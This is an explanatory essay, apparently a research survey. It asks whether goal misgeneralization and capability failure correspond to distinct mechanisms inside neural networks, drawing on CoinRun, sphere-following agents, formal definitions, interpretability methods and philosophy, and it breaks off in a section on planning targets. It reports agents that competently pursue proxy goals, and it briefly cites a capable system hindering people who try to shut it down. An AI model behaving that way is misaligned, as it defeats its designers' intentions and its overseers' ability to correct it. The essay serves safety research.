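# Goal failure and capability failure: does the distinction match a division inside neural networks?

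## Two ways a trained agent can fail in a new situation

Goal misgeneralization, or goal failure for short, occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers wanted. AI safety researchers contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent's skills fail and it freezes, blunders or moves at random.

Most of the clear examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game. At each step the agent receives an observation, usually the picture on the screen, and picks an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The designers write the reward function, the rule that determines the reward, so that the agent earns a high total when it achieves the outcome they want, called the intended goal.

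An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy. It takes in pixel values, passes them through layers of simple numerical units, and outputs a probability for each possible action. An untrained network acts more or less at random. Over millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Reward shapes the connections during training, but no step writes a goal into the network. After training, the connections alone determine how the agent responds to what it observes.

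The agent's behaviour after training depends on how closely new situations resemble the ones it trained on. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Some shifts are harmless. For example, an agent trained on thousands of mazes can usually handle another of the same kind. Other shifts break a regularity that held throughout training but that nobody had thought about.

### The coin at the end of the level

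CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers use to test how well agents play levels they weren't trained on. The agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else was rewarded. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching the coin.

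The experimenters then put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still clearing obstacles and dodging enemies. It had kept its skills but was heading to the wrong place. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward didn't favor either one. A target like "go right", which coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it later, is called a proxy goal.

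Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a different network, and their agent also ran to the end. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had apparently been collecting coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than the baseline predicted, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour. The basic result also fits another proxy, heading for the tall wall at the end, but further tests by the same team favoured "go right" as a description of the policy.

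Slightly more varied training largely fixes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. Shah and colleagues varied its position within the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere. Agents of this kind can evidently learn to pursue the coin, but the original levels never required them to.

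### The agent with its view upside down

Capability failure is easy to produce in the same game. In slides for a talk on their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrated it by changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's input image. The standard example comes from Shah and colleagues, who produced both kinds of failure in one agent.

The agent moves through a three-dimensional simulated world full of obstacles and has to visit a set of coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes each episode, and the agent does not know it at the start. It gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The trained agent typically gets the order right on its first try by following the bot.

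Shah and colleagues then flipped the agent's view vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent after that. This is a capability failure because its behaviour didn't plausibly serve any goal, intended or not.

They then restored the agent's normal view and replaced the expert bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, avoiding obstacles as well as before but incurring repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. The reward function had been correct throughout, but the agent pursued the partner bot's path, which had always led to reward in training.

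The same network produced both results, so the two labels describe how an agent behaves under a particular shift, not what type of agent it is. A different shift can make the same agent fail in the other way.

An agent can also keep acting purposefully outside its training when the new situation wasn't designed to mislead it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then put each agent in new mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. Training had not prepared the agents for these choices, but the choices were strikingly coherent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about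 90% of the remaining pairs. However, these were small agents in toy mazes.

### Where the distinction came from

The idea predates the experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) were concerned with networks that might come to run their own search for actions that score well on some internal objective. They imagined an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go reliably to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. If it went to the red objects, its capabilities would have generalised but its objective would not have.

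One of the co-authors, Mikulik (2019), proposed in *2-D Robustness*, a short online post, that robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working in new conditions, has two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". A single score can't distinguish a system that breaks from one that competently does the wrong thing. On this view, more robustness is not always an improvement, because a system that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong objective may be worse than one that is totally confused.

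Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the axes. A reader suggested measuring the capability axis by inferring from the agent's behaviour in the new setting what reward it seems to be pursuing, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do as well on that reward.

The vocabulary took longer to settle. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) used the terms "objective robustness" and "capability robustness", and an early version of the CoinRun paper accordingly reported "objective robustness failures". Langosco and colleagues later adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, partly to distinguish the phenomenon from reward misspecification, in which the designers write down the wrong reward function. The CoinRun reward function was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so.

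All of these researchers regard goal failure as more dangerous than capability failure. Langosco and colleagues say that an incapable agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Mikulik's example is a system competent enough to hinder people who try to shut it down. The spheres environment gives a modest example. An agent that stands still or wanders at random there usually scores 0 or 1, while one that follows the anti-expert ends with a clearly negative total.

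There is less evidence about how often each failure will occur. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show goal failure, so we can't infer much from them about how common it is. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated the question in large language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. They gave each model the same question or task many times and split its error into a consistent part, which repeated across attempts, and a variable part, which differed between them. The variable part made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

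That is a useful corrective to a literature focused on goal failure, though the two ways of dividing errors do not match exactly. An agent that got stuck in the same corner on every attempt would fail consistently, but it would still be a capability failure.

### Looking inside a network

Researchers can read and overwrite any number in a trained network, which is far more than a neurologist can do with a brain. The difficulty is working out what the numbers mean, and four concepts come up constantly in that work.

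An activation is the number that a unit outputs for a given input. The connections stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every new frame of the game. A single unit rarely has one clear meaning. The position of the coin might correspond to a pattern across hundreds of units, each of which is also part of other patterns.

A probe is a small model trained to predict some piece of information from a network's activations. To build one for CoinRun, a researcher would record the activations and the coin's position on many frames, fit a simple formula that predicts the position from the activations, and test it on new frames. Accurate predictions would show that the activations contain the coin's position, but not that the policy uses it. The agent could still run past the coin.

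Ablation tests more directly what the network uses. The researcher removes part of the network, or sets its activations to zero, and observes how behaviour changes. The result is also called a lesion, by analogy with brain damage. If an agent with certain units silenced still headed right but kept running into enemies, those units would seem to matter for dodging. However, silencing units can push the rest of the network into states that never arose in training, so the resulting behaviour may be poor evidence of what the units normally do.

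Activation patching replaces activations instead of deleting them. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, say a frame with the coin ahead of the agent and an otherwise identical frame with the coin behind it, and copies some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the agent then acts as it did in the first run, the copied activations carry information that its choice of action depends on. The network produces the copied values by itself, but their combination with the second run's other activations may still be unusual.

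Each of these methods works most naturally on a single moment, but a failure unfolds over time. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a case study of language-model agents that navigate web pages, explains that the cause may be spread over many steps, the environment changes at each step, and the outcome depends on the surroundings as well as the model. Game-playing agents are easier to analyze. The CoinRun network of Langosco and colleagues has no memory, so each action depends only on the current frame. Even so, a run counts as a goal failure because of the agent's whole path past the coin, which no single frame shows.

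Researchers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by the agent's behavior, without examining its network. In their CoinRun tallies, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Shah and colleagues also relied on where the agent moved and what it scored.

Readers questioned the distinction early. A reader commenting on Mikulik's post asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Someone suggested an image classifier that mislabels a picture, and the reader asked why that didn't count as failing at the objective "classify pandas accurately". A commenter on Hubinger's post, writing for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, predicted that performance would improve smoothly with more computing power and data, with no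 "clear divide" between the two kinds of robustness.

A trained network might contain one part that sets the agent's goal and another that gets the agent to it. Running past the coin and getting stuck at the top of the map could then be faults in different parts. Or the same connections might do both jobs, in which case "goal failure" and "capability failure" would describe only how a failure looks from outside.

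## Goal failure and capability failure as defined by behaviour

Researchers use two main definitions of goal failure, both based on behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of explanation fit the agent's path. Shah and colleagues also consider what the agent could do after a little more training. Both definitions give the same result on the standard examples, but an agent can meet one definition and not the other.

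### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues adapt a framework by their co-author Laurent Orseau that uses "agent" more narrowly than usual, to mean something that acts to earn some reward. A device follows a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action, without aiming at anything. An observer records the path a policy takes and calculates how probable that path would be if the policy were an agent and if it were a device.

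For the agent description, the observer lists possible reward functions and gives each a prior, a weight for how plausible it is before any evidence comes in. The observer then estimates how likely something pursuing each reward function would be to take the recorded path. The weighted sum of these probabilities is the agent mixture. The device mixture is the same kind of sum over a list of devices:

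P(path | agent) = sum over reward functions R of P(path | R) × prior(R)

P(path | device) = sum over devices d of P(path | d) × prior(d)

Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. If reward is low and the paths are more probable under the device mixture, the failure is one of capability. The same calculation ranks the candidate goals, because the posterior probability of each goal R is proportional to P(path | R) × prior(R). Several goals may still tie, since behaviour cannot in general identify a single reward function.

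Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of scripted path. In the training condition, the path runs from a random start to a goal in a fixed square. For goal failure, they moved the goal but kept the path running to the old square. For capability failure, they imitated a policy that had memorised a single route. From a new start, this policy moves at random for 50 steps unless it reaches the route, which it then follows. The fourth kind of path represents a robust policy, which takes the shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is.

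The list of goals gave equal weight to every accessible square. The devices could detect only the type of cell directly in front of them, such as a wall or an empty space. Both descriptions allowed for occasional random moves. The results are negative logarithms of path probabilities, so a smaller number means a more probable path.

| Path | −log P, agent mixture | −log P, device mixture | Published probability of "agent" |
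|---|---|---|---|
| Training condition | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal failure | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the goal failure row, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the path is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times more probable under the agent mixture. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the probability of "agent" is about 8,000,000/8,000,001, which is closer to 1 than the published 0.9999.

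In the capability failure row, by contrast, the ratio is e^(69 − 72), or about 0.05, which gives a probability of 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 0.047. The published figure is 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.6 between the logarithms instead of 3. Rounding can explain this, because two numbers that round to 72 and 69 could differ by anything from 2 to 4.

The formula gives the expected answer in all four cases, but the experimenters wrote the paths as clear examples rather than taking them from a trained network. The margin for capability failure is also small, because neither description explains a random walk well. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to specify and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

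### What the agent could be tuned to do

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering.

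The definition builds on two simpler ones. A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a better prompt or training on a small amount of extra data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without tuning.

Goal failure requires that, in the new setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and state that the definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal". Langosco and colleagues are similarly cautious, and describe an agent that "appears to optimize" a different reward.

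### An agent on which the definitions disagree

The capability requirement is the main difference between the two definitions, and a small change to the gridworld illustrates it. Suppose that a policy is a lookup table that stores one move for each square and takes only its own position as input. The goal never moved during training, so the table gives the shortest path to the goal's square from anywhere. When the designers then place the goal at random in each episode, the policy keeps going to the old square.

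Its paths are exactly those in the goal failure row of the table above. This is a goal failure by the standard of Langosco and colleagues, with odds of 8 million to one in favour of "agent".

Shah and colleagues would have to call it a capability failure. No set of entries in the table could make the policy reach a goal that moves every episode, because the policy has no information about where the goal is. They reason the same way about a toy flight-booking assistant that ranks flights by price, number of stops and whether they fly at night. Changing its weights would be enough to make it choose the most expensive flight, but they say it isn't capable of minimising daytime flights because that would need a feature it doesn't have.

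This second verdict depends on the tuning budget. Suppose the policy does receive the goal's position but learned to ignore it because the position never changed in training. Learning to reach a moving goal from scratch might take a million steps, while retraining this policy might take 300,000. Shah and colleagues set no threshold for "quickly", so two observers could look at the same network and the same behaviour and disagree about whether the failure is a goal failure or a capability failure.

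The first verdict depends on the priors. If the list of goals were 8 million times longer, and none of the added goals helped to explain the path, the odds would fall to even. In practice, gaps in the list matter more. Every goal on the gridworld list is a single square, so a policy that competently patrolled the edge of the grid would match none of them and might be classified as a device. The result also depends on which devices are listed. The lookup table is also a fixed rule from observations to actions, and the only reason it isn't classified as a device is that the devices on the list can't observe their own position.

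Shah and colleagues use no fixed list, but they still need to limit what counts as "some other goal". The agent with the upside-down view, their standard example of capability failure, is perfect at staying near the top of the map. If a short run of training on flipped images restored its skills, it would also meet the capability requirement. When choosing their examples, they rule out such cases by requiring that the agent do nearly as well as possible at a non-trivial task. They leave the observer to judge which tasks are non-trivial.

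Goals can also come in degrees. In another environment used by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between wanting shields only when there are monsters and always preferring shields to apples, and neither extreme describes its behaviour well.

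### Where perception belongs

Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function". The dynamics are the rules for how actions change the world, such as how far a jump carries the agent.

Errors of perception are hard to classify as either goal failures or capability failures. Designers define reward over the state of the game, including the coin's actual position, but the network receives only pixels. An agent that has learned exactly how jumping works could still run past a coin because it did not detect the coin.

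Langosco and colleagues treat a case like this as goal failure. In their introduction, they describe an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new place and competently navigates to the wrong position. Shah and colleagues instead count perception as a capability. They discuss an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. They list its capability as detecting image features and its unintended goal as detecting snow. On this view, the goal determines which detected features affect the answer. Langosco and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of failure can easily be separated in classifiers.

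*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a formal treatment, also groups perception with capability. One of its proofs concerns two goals that require the same behaviour in every training situation but conflict badly in some other situation. It shows that training that guarantees only a capable agent may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The agent in the proof has a correct model of its environment, apart from what it values, and the paper says that robust capability almost guarantees such a model. An agent that misread its surroundings would therefore usually fail the test for capability, even if it moved purposefully.

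Choosing a goal can require skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. It accepts the distinction as a sensible abstraction from behaviour. However, to judge a proposed target, the agent has to estimate whether and how it could reach it, which depends on its capabilities. Better estimates reduce both kinds of failure, because they make the agent less likely to adopt a bad target and less likely to fail on the way to a good one.

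These disagreements matter for any agent that goes to the wrong object, such as one trained to reach a yellow line that heads for a yellow gem. Whether its goal or its capability has failed may depend on which of the two the observer counts perception as part of.

### Measuring capability separately

A tuning run is one way to find out what an agent could do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used another. They measured a model's skill at each part of a task separately, then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. Their score is:

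goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result at this level of skill − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its skills, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Because the score compares the model with the best result its own skills allow, an unskilled model can still score 1.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. In a separate test, the same model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices of blocks by a model with errors of that size. If random choices gave towers of 15 cm on average, the simulation gave 18 cm and the real model reached 17 cm, the real model's score would be (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

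Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the arrangement. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when left to do the whole task. The length of the conversation therefore doesn't fully explain their weaker results on the whole task.

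Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest. *GDM paper*, a short online commentary on the study, reports scores above 95% for both and above 70% for GPT-4, and concludes that the test was already too easy to be useful for comparing later models. It also notes that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts.

The score separates unused skill from missing skill if the models use their full skill on the small tests, which is roughly what Everitt and colleagues assume. They would underestimate a model's skill and overestimate its goal-directedness if it used less than its full skill on those tests too.

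Everitt and colleagues' score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, not what else it might be pursuing. They note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. A low score could therefore reflect either a rival goal like this or a failure to apply a skill. A negative score would be more informative, because the spheres agent that followed the anti-expert would score below zero, whereas one that got stuck would score about zero.

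Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate text mazes, some of which contained a useless key with no door to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Its moves alone don't show whether it was distracted or had acquired a weak goal of collecting keys.

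### Starting from the proxy

Goal failure is easier to identify when researchers specify the proxy in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) starts with a true goal, a proxy goal and a large set of levels. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. In the dangerous kind of distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a small share α of levels in training and a larger share β in deployment.

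Their first theorem shows why ordinary training can fail. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most α in training, so training can select it if α is no larger than ε. In deployment, that policy can lose more than β × C. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, C is 0.5 and all deployment levels are distinguishing levels (β = 1), a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.5 in deployment.

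The second theorem concerns regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible in a level. Suppose training minimises regret under the worst possible mix of levels. A policy that can observe the whole level could in principle have zero regret on every level. If such a policy comes within ε of that optimum, its regret is at most ε on any mix, including the one in deployment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both ideas with a simulated mouse that had to find cheese, usually in the corner of a maze. Under ordinary training, the mouse kept favouring the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. With methods that selected high-regret levels, 1% or less was enough. In a harder environment with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return poorly.

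To confirm goal failure, the team checked that the failing agents still earned a high return on the proxy. This is a clearer test than comparing agents with devices, but it works only if someone has already thought of the right proxy. The regret guarantee doesn't depend on the distinction, because regret includes any shortfall on the true goal. Keeping regret low everywhere therefore prevents capability failures as well.

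### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected to the term "misgeneralization" in a 2023 post, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He imagined two AI systems that made people happy in training. One pursued a faulty concept of happiness and later locked people in cells and drugged them. The other had a mixture of goals, none of them happiness, that happened to produce pleasant behaviour together until its circumstances changed.

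Soares thought the word "misgeneralization" was misleading for both systems, but especially for the second. He argued that primates had never been pursuing a concept of reproductive fitness, so they did not extend that concept incorrectly when they invented condoms. He also thought the two systems needed different remedies, since the first would need a better concept of happiness and the second would have to be made to care about one concept in particular.

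Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that "generalization" need not refer to anything the AI does in its head. An agent receives rewards in some situations and then acts in others, and its behaviour in those other situations is how it generalized. The "mis" means that the behaviour was wrong by the programmer's standard, as when someone says that a program did the wrong thing. Another commenter applied "misgeneralizes" to the "behavioral goal", the goal that an observer ascribes to a system to predict what it will do.

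One of Langosco's co-authors wrote in the same discussion that if the designers had rewarded the first system for making people happy, and drugged people counted as happy, the system would still be doing well on its training objective. Its failure would then be reward misspecification, and only the second system would be a case of goal misgeneralization. He also called his team's definition flawed in many ways. For example, its reward functions cover only the states of the training environment, while an agent's inner goal might concern things beyond it. But he knew of no alternative without similarly large flaws.

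Byrnes's reading fits both published definitions, since neither requires an internal concept that could be extended wrongly. It also means that "goal failure" can cover systems with very different internals, which was part of Soares's complaint. Another commenter doubted that even Soares's two systems differed in kind. The commenter saw only a "fuzzy spectrum" between one clean but wrong goal and a jumble of many small ones, with no natural dividing line.

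## What would count as a real division inside a network

Philosophers say that a good classification carves nature at its joints. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the source of the image, Socrates recommends dividing things "where the natural joints are" instead of breaking them like a bad carver. A joint is a division in the thing itself and not only in how people describe it. A group whose boundaries follow such divisions is a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as an example. Members of a natural kind should share properties, and a scientist who studies some members should be able to draw conclusions about others. The category "culinary vegetables" is useful but reflects the interests of cooks. The name "jade" covers two distinct minerals, although jade looks like a single natural kind.

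"Goal failure" could resemble any of these three, but finding several mechanisms behind it would not automatically discredit the label. Neuroscientists commonly assume that they must split a category if each instance of it depends on two or more distinct mechanisms. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004) examines the limits of that inference, using the distinction between declarative memory, for facts and events, and procedural memory, for skills. The philosopher John Dupré, whose view the encyclopedia describes, holds that the world has many real divisions that cut across one another. On this view, a network could have a real division between goal and competence as well as other real divisions.

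Someone who says that the distinction between goal failure and capability failure is real might mean any of four things:

1. The labels help to predict behaviour. If we know that the CoinRun agent "goes right", we can predict what it will do when the coin is somewhere else.
2. The network has a separable objective, an internal variable that sets what the agent pursues and that someone could change while the agent's competence stayed the same.
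3. Goal and competence sit in different parts of the network, so damage to one part could spare the other.
4. The failures that observers label "goal" have different internal causes from the failures that they label "capability".

The first three claims are ordered from weakest to strongest. The last claim is about what goes wrong when a network fails, and it could be false even if the network has separate parts for goal and competence.

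### When a goal description is justified

Prediction alone is a weak test of whether a system has a goal, since we can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room to be at 68 degrees. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test. The thermostat's switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. This one mechanism explains everything that the supposed desire explains, so Bennett rejects as false the claim that the thermostat has the desire. He would do the same for a chameleon catching flies if a simple physical link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement turned out to explain the behaviour.

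An animal searching for food, by contrast, may run, climb, dig or keep still, and it responds to many sights, smells and sounds. In each case, the animal had evidence that a certain movement would get it food, and made that movement. Under Bennett's "unity condition", a goal description is justified when it covers a class of behaviour that no single mechanistic rule covers, by which he means a rule linking one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement. The condition is a matter of degree. A goal that unites thousands of mechanisms clearly meets it, while one that unites only a few is a borderline case.

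Christopher Peacocke, another philosopher, objected that the condition would deny goals to a creature that had only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that the condition is right to do so if the creature responds to only one kind of stimulus, but that the creature meets the condition if it makes the same movement in response to many different clues.

If the CoinRun network only implemented the rule "hold right, and jump when something is in the way", the agent would be much like the chameleon, and Bennett would not credit it with a goal of going right. The goal description would be justified if the agent instead reached the end through many different manoeuvres, each triggered by different cues.

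However, a network can meet the unity condition without storing the goal anywhere. A hundred unrelated habits that all led to food would meet it, and so would one internal variable that fed into a hundred skills. Bennett's test is therefore a better standard for the claim about prediction, but passing it does not show that an agent has a separable objective.

### A target that someone could change

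In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on an alignment research forum, Xu distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic goal-directedness. An agent is behaviourally goal-directed if describing its goals is a good way to predict what it does. It is mechanistically goal-directed if its internals can be separated into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The part that holds the goal should also be relatively compact.

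Xu's analogy comes from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is a simple machine that moves between internal states as it reads symbols. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol, while a nondeterministic one may have several. For every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that gives the same outputs, usually with far more states, so the outputs alone can't show which type a machine is. Xu conjectures that behaviourally goal-directed agents will also be mechanistically goal-directed under certain assumptions, perhaps that their goals are complicated enough and their environments diverse enough. Xu leaves open how much optimisation a collection of rules of thumb could replace.

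A separable objective requires less than Xu's definition because it doesn't require an optimisation process. An agent that stored a pair of coordinates and followed a fixed rule for steering towards them would have a separable objective. But the variable that stores the objective must work for many targets and in many situations. Otherwise every network would qualify, because someone could retrain it to pursue something else and call all its connections together "the variable".

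A network can have a separable objective even if goal and competence share all their units. For example, an agent might need two numbers, the column its target is in (*g*) and the number of squares to the next obstacle (*c*). If the network encodes them in two units, one that outputs *g* + *c* and one that outputs *g* − *c*, later layers can recover *g* as half the sum of the outputs and *c* as half their difference.

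If the target is in column 6 and the obstacle is 2 squares away, the units output 8 and 4. To send the agent to column 9, a researcher adds 3 to both outputs, making them 11 and 7. The recovered target is now (11 + 7) / 2 = 9, and the recovered distance is still (11 − 7) / 2 = 2. The agent heads for the new column and avoids obstacles just as well as before. If the researcher instead silences the first unit, the outputs are 0 and 4, which give a target of 2 and an obstacle distance of −2, both wrong. The target has its own direction in the space of activations but no unit of its own, so removing single units would never reveal it.

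Parts of a system can count as separate even if they interact. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, used the term "nearly decomposable" for systems in which interactions are strong within each part but weak between parts. His example is a building with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in hours, while differences between rooms last for days. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperatures.

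Goal and competence could likewise count as separate parts of a network even if some connections ran between them. Simon's definition sets no universal threshold for how weak those connections must be, so the choice is partly the observer's. The result also depends on how long the agent is observed. Changing an agent's target might not affect how well it makes its next jump, but over a whole level the new target would lead it past different obstacles. If the agent then crashed more often, the cause might be a harder route rather than reduced competence. A fair test would compare it with an agent trained to reach the new target by a similar route.

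### A planner with the joint built in

Some agents have separate parts for goal and competence because engineers designed them that way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models. The transition model, p(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. The reward model, p(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), predicts how much reward a state brings.

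Their example is PlaNet, an agent from 2018, which has a third learned model that estimates the current state from past observations and actions. At each step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions. The transition model predicts where each would lead, and the reward model estimates the total reward along the way. PlaNet uses these estimates to refine its choice of sequence. An engineer could replace the reward model and leave the transition model alone, which would give the agent a different goal with the same knowledge of how the world works.

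Ngo and colleagues use this kind of planner to explain why the distinction matters. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model were systematically biased, better predictions could increase goal failures, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

For example, suppose the reward model gives a high score to a red sphere, but reaching the sphere loses the agent one point. With a poor transition model, the agent reaches the sphere in 20% of episodes and gets stuck in the other 80%, scoring zero, so its average score is −0.2. With a better transition model, it reaches the sphere in 90% of episodes, and its average falls to −0.9. Capability failures drop from 80% to 10%, while goal failures rise from 20% to 90%. An engineer who looked only at the average score might conclude that the new transition model was worse.

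This is a good case for a joint between goal and competence, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of failure always have different causes. It is easy to imagine faults in the same planner that cross the line:

| Fault | What the agent does | Label from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model overrates red spheres | Goes efficiently to red spheres | Goal failure |
| Reward model's scores fluctuate in unfamiliar scenes | Keeps changing direction and gets nowhere | Capability failure |
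| Transition model misjudges the length of jumps | Falls into pits | Capability failure |
| Transition model predicts that touching the end wall collects the coin | Runs skilfully to the wall | Goal failure |
| State model misplaces objects | Hits obstacles, or goes efficiently to the wrong place | Either |

In the end-wall example, the reward model correctly gives a high score for collecting the coin. The agent has a false belief about how to collect it, but its path could look the same as that of an agent that values the wall. Both of the other models depend on the state model, so errors in the state model can affect both. If the state model places the coin where a gem is, the planner may travel competently to the gem. If it places a wall one square too far to the left, the same planner may walk into the wall.

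Conversely, the two kinds of failure could have different causes even in an agent with no separable objective. For instance, turning the picture upside down might produce activations unlike any from training, while moving the coin might leave the activations within their usual range. A researcher could then tell the two failures apart by their internal causes, even though neither cause was a fault in a "goal part" or a "competence part".

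Even PlaNet's design does not guarantee that its reward model contains goals. Ngo and colleagues say that the model would contain goals if it had learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but that it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. They also think that a single network with no built-in planner could learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations. They say that the extent to which existing networks do this is an important open question. In one car-racing experiment they cite, agents trained only to earn reward also learned to predict the results of their actions.

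### Targets that no one can reach

Target-assisted planning is a harder test of the claim about causes. In this method, a learned generator proposes targets, usually intermediate states on the way to the final goal, and the agent plans how to reach them. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the generator proposes targets that the agent can't reach.

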